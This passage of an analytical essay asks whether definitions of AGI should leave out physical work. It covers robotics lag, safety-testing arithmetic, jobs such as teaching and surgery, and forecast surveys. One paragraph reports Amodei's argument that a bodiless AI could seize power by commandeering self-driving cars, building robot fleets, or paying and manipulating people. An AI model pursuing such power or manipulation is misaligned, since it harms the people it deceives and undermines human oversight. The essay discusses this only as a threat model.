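The founders of AI treated what educated people found difficult as the core of intelligence, and defining AGI without physical work such as cooking and plumbing could repeat their mistake. *Unsocial Intelligence* makes a version of this criticism, arguing that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement that affects what companies build. It also calls DeepMind's decision to exclude physical tasks "unexplained". This is slightly unfair to Morris and colleagues, who do mention that AI's physical abilities lag behind its cognitive ones, though that only partly explains the decision.

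Dropping physical work from the definition of AGI is suspicious because machines do it badly. If people remove whatever machines do badly, they can claim that AGI has arrived on time whatever machines can do. The usual complaint is the opposite, that people stop counting a task as intelligence once machines master it.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues kept some abilities that machines performed badly on. When they scored GPT-5 in 2025, it got 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories and 4 out of 10 for vision. They also describe a model without long-term memory as having a kind of amnesia, however high its total score. So the charge of convenience doesn't explain their list very well. The charge is stronger against Morris and colleagues, who cite only machines' poor performance as a reason to exclude physical work.

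Turing's comparison with a man racing an aeroplane gives a reason to separate cognitive from physical work that doesn't depend on what machines are good at. The reason works for strength and speed, but less well for folding a shirt, where most of the difficulty is in seeing the cloth and working out how to move it. Defenders of the separation could probably answer most of the criticism by giving every system separate scores for cognitive and physical work, so that nobody mistakes the cognitive score for a measure of both.

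### Would cognitive AI soon produce capable robots?

The separation would matter much less if physical automation followed cognitive AI within a year or two. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the idea that such systems could seize power, but replies that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. They could also pay or manipulate people to act for them, and people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met.

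An AI could have power in the physical world by paying people to act for it, but this wouldn't automate physical work, because people would still be doing it. The stronger argument for automation is that AI could do the research needed to build better robots. A good household robot requires better designs, control programs, simulators and ways of learning from video. All of this is cognitive work, and millions of AI systems with expert skills, working without rest, could do a lot of it at once. McCarthy believed that AI was held back by a lack of ideas, and if that is also true of robotics, such systems could find the ideas quickly.

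But some stages do not speed up when the thinking does. If a project needs T_think years of thought and T_physical years of building, collecting data and testing, and AI thinks s times as fast as people, the project takes:

T = T_physical + T_think ÷ s

Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If people would need ten years to develop a reliable household robot, four for thinking and six for everything else, making only the thinking 100 times faster would still leave slightly more than six years of work. Amodei acknowledges in his definition that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system.

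Hardware is one of the obstacles to automating physical work. It requires building factories, motors and hands, and Brooks argues that engineers don't yet know what a robot's sense of touch should record. Another obstacle is the shortage of data on handling objects.

Safety testing also takes time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in N hours, its makers need about 3N hours of operation with no injuries. For a limit of one injury per million hours, that is three million hours. A company could finish in about 125 days if nobody got hurt and the design did not change during the test, but it would need a thousand working robots running day and night.

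These calculations hold the amount of physical work fixed, but better ideas might reduce it. An accurate simulator could replace most of the practice, a more efficient learner could need only hours of data, and robots could help build more robots. The six years in the example might then become two.

No existing system fairly tests which side is right. AI solved famous mathematics problems in 2026 while robots were failing half of the longer chores in simulated kitchens, so great cognitive ability in some fields does not immediately produce a dexterous robot. But current models are still worse than good employees at research projects, and Amodei's argument is about systems that are better at them than anyone. The lag between cognitive and physical automation could be short, but it probably won't be zero, and even a short lag makes separate definitions useful.

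### A teacher, a surgeon, a driver and two others

The line between cognitive and physical work looks clear for a programmer and a bricklayer. Other jobs are more awkward.

| Job | Usually done in person? | Needs skilled hands? | What can pass through a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Yes | Not very | Explaining, answering questions, marking |
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Diagnosis, planning and some operations by robot |
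| Driver | Yes | Not very | All the driving, if the car has the right equipment |
| Operator of a remote robot | No | Yes | Everything |
| Laboratory scientist | Partly | Sometimes | Planning, analysis and control of some equipment |

Teachers usually work in person but, as Erdil noted, don't need much dexterity, so AI could do much of their work through a screen and a loudspeaker. But it could not walk over to a crying seven-year-old or stop a fight. Parents might also want a person in the room because of trust, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño count as a separate barrier from the physical one. Whether teaching is "primarily non-physical", as the Forecasting Research Institute's wording requires, therefore depends a lot on the children's age.

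Surgery is presumably a physical occupation, so the same wording excludes all of it, even the diagnosis and planning that a surgeon does at a desk. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the general reasoning involved but not the operation. Grace and colleagues count everything, and they asked people about surgeons and truck drivers before asking about all occupations.

Driving requires good perception and quick reactions but very little handling of objects. In a car with electronic controls, the inputs are images and other sensor readings, and the outputs are a few numbers for steering, braking and acceleration. Under the definition of cognitive work used here, driving such a car is therefore cognitive, while driving an old truck with a manual gearbox is physical. It seems strange that the classification depends on the equipment already installed in the vehicle, since the skill is almost the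 same.

Remote-controlled robots make the problem worse. A person who folds shirts by steering a distant robot is literally working remotely, so an AI that can do every remote job must be able to fold shirts through that robot. Amodei's wording requires skill at any "remote operations" that the interface allows. Robot operators often use special controllers, which a strict reader could exclude because Amodei's interface consists of a mouse, keyboard, video and audio. But it would be odd if a cheap controller determined whether folding a shirt is a physical task or a cognitive one.

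Comparing an AI with the remote operator also tests the argument about actuators. If a person can fold a shirt through a robot and an AI with the same robot, cameras and controls cannot, the AI fails because it lacks the skill of control, not because of the hardware. *AI Evaluation* would count that skill, but Hendrycks and colleagues would not. If even a skilled operator fails, for instance because the gripper is too coarse to pick up a coin, the problem may well be the hardware. A definition meant to measure only the mind could include every physical task that people can do through the same robot.

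Laboratory science involves both cognitive and physical work. An AI can choose an experiment, order the materials, direct the equipment and analyse the results, and Amodei's definition includes all of these tasks. It may still need a technician to load samples or repair a pump. A senior scientist who has students do the bench work is still doing science, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. But the cells in a dish won't grow faster for either of them, and an AI without a technician can't do the experiment at all.

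### When the line changes the verdict

Many systems fall short of AGI whether or not the definition includes physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% under a definition that leaves out physical work, so neither was AGI even by that standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims about AGI, also concludes that the systems of 2025 were not AGI, because this kind of definition requires a system to match people across the whole range of abilities.

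Suppose, though, that the test also included the six physical and sensory abilities, each with the same weight as the original ten. If GPT-5 scored zero on all six, its total would be:

57% × 10 ÷ 16 ≈ 36%

A system with a perfect score on the original test would get 62.5% on the broader one, so it would count as AGI under the existing definition but fall far short under the broader one. Whether a definition includes physical work matters most for this sort of system, which can do anything a person can do at a desk but can't do physical tasks such as repairing a tap.

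Such a system, if it were cheap enough and on sale, would also meet the definitions used by the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. It would not meet the criteria in either of Grace and colleagues' questions, and it would also fail the 2019 wording if more than a tenth of O*NET tasks need hands. It might or might not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. A robot with the opposite abilities, excellent at farming, building and cleaning but unable to write a letter, would fail every cognitive definition. It might still do most of the world's work, measured by hours, which would give it a claim to be AGI under the charter, though few people would accept that claim.

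It would be useful to know how far the line moves the expected date, but the surveys can't show this. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave even odds of machines beating people at every task by 2047, and of all occupations being automatable only by 2116. If occupations consist of tasks, this makes no sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every job:

P(every task by t) ≤ P(every occupation by t)

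Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest that people may think of physical handling when they read about occupations and not when they read about tasks. Thinking through specific jobs may also have made people more cautious, or some may have estimated when companies would adopt the technology rather than when it would be possible. If the first explanation is right, many experts separate cognitive from physical work even when a question tells them to include everything.

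Comparing different surveys is no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI at 2050 in the median, later than the 2047 of Grace and colleagues, even though their definition leaves out physical work. They also gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it happens. Without that assumption, the point of even odds comes somewhat later:

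50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%

This falls between the experts' median of 2050 and the 75% point of their conditional forecast, 2065. The AI Futures Project's respondents had a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. The forecasts differ in who made them, how well the AI must perform and how much it may cost, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of leaving out physical tasks. A survey could measure it by randomly assigning similar people one of two versions of the same definition, with or without the physical tasks.
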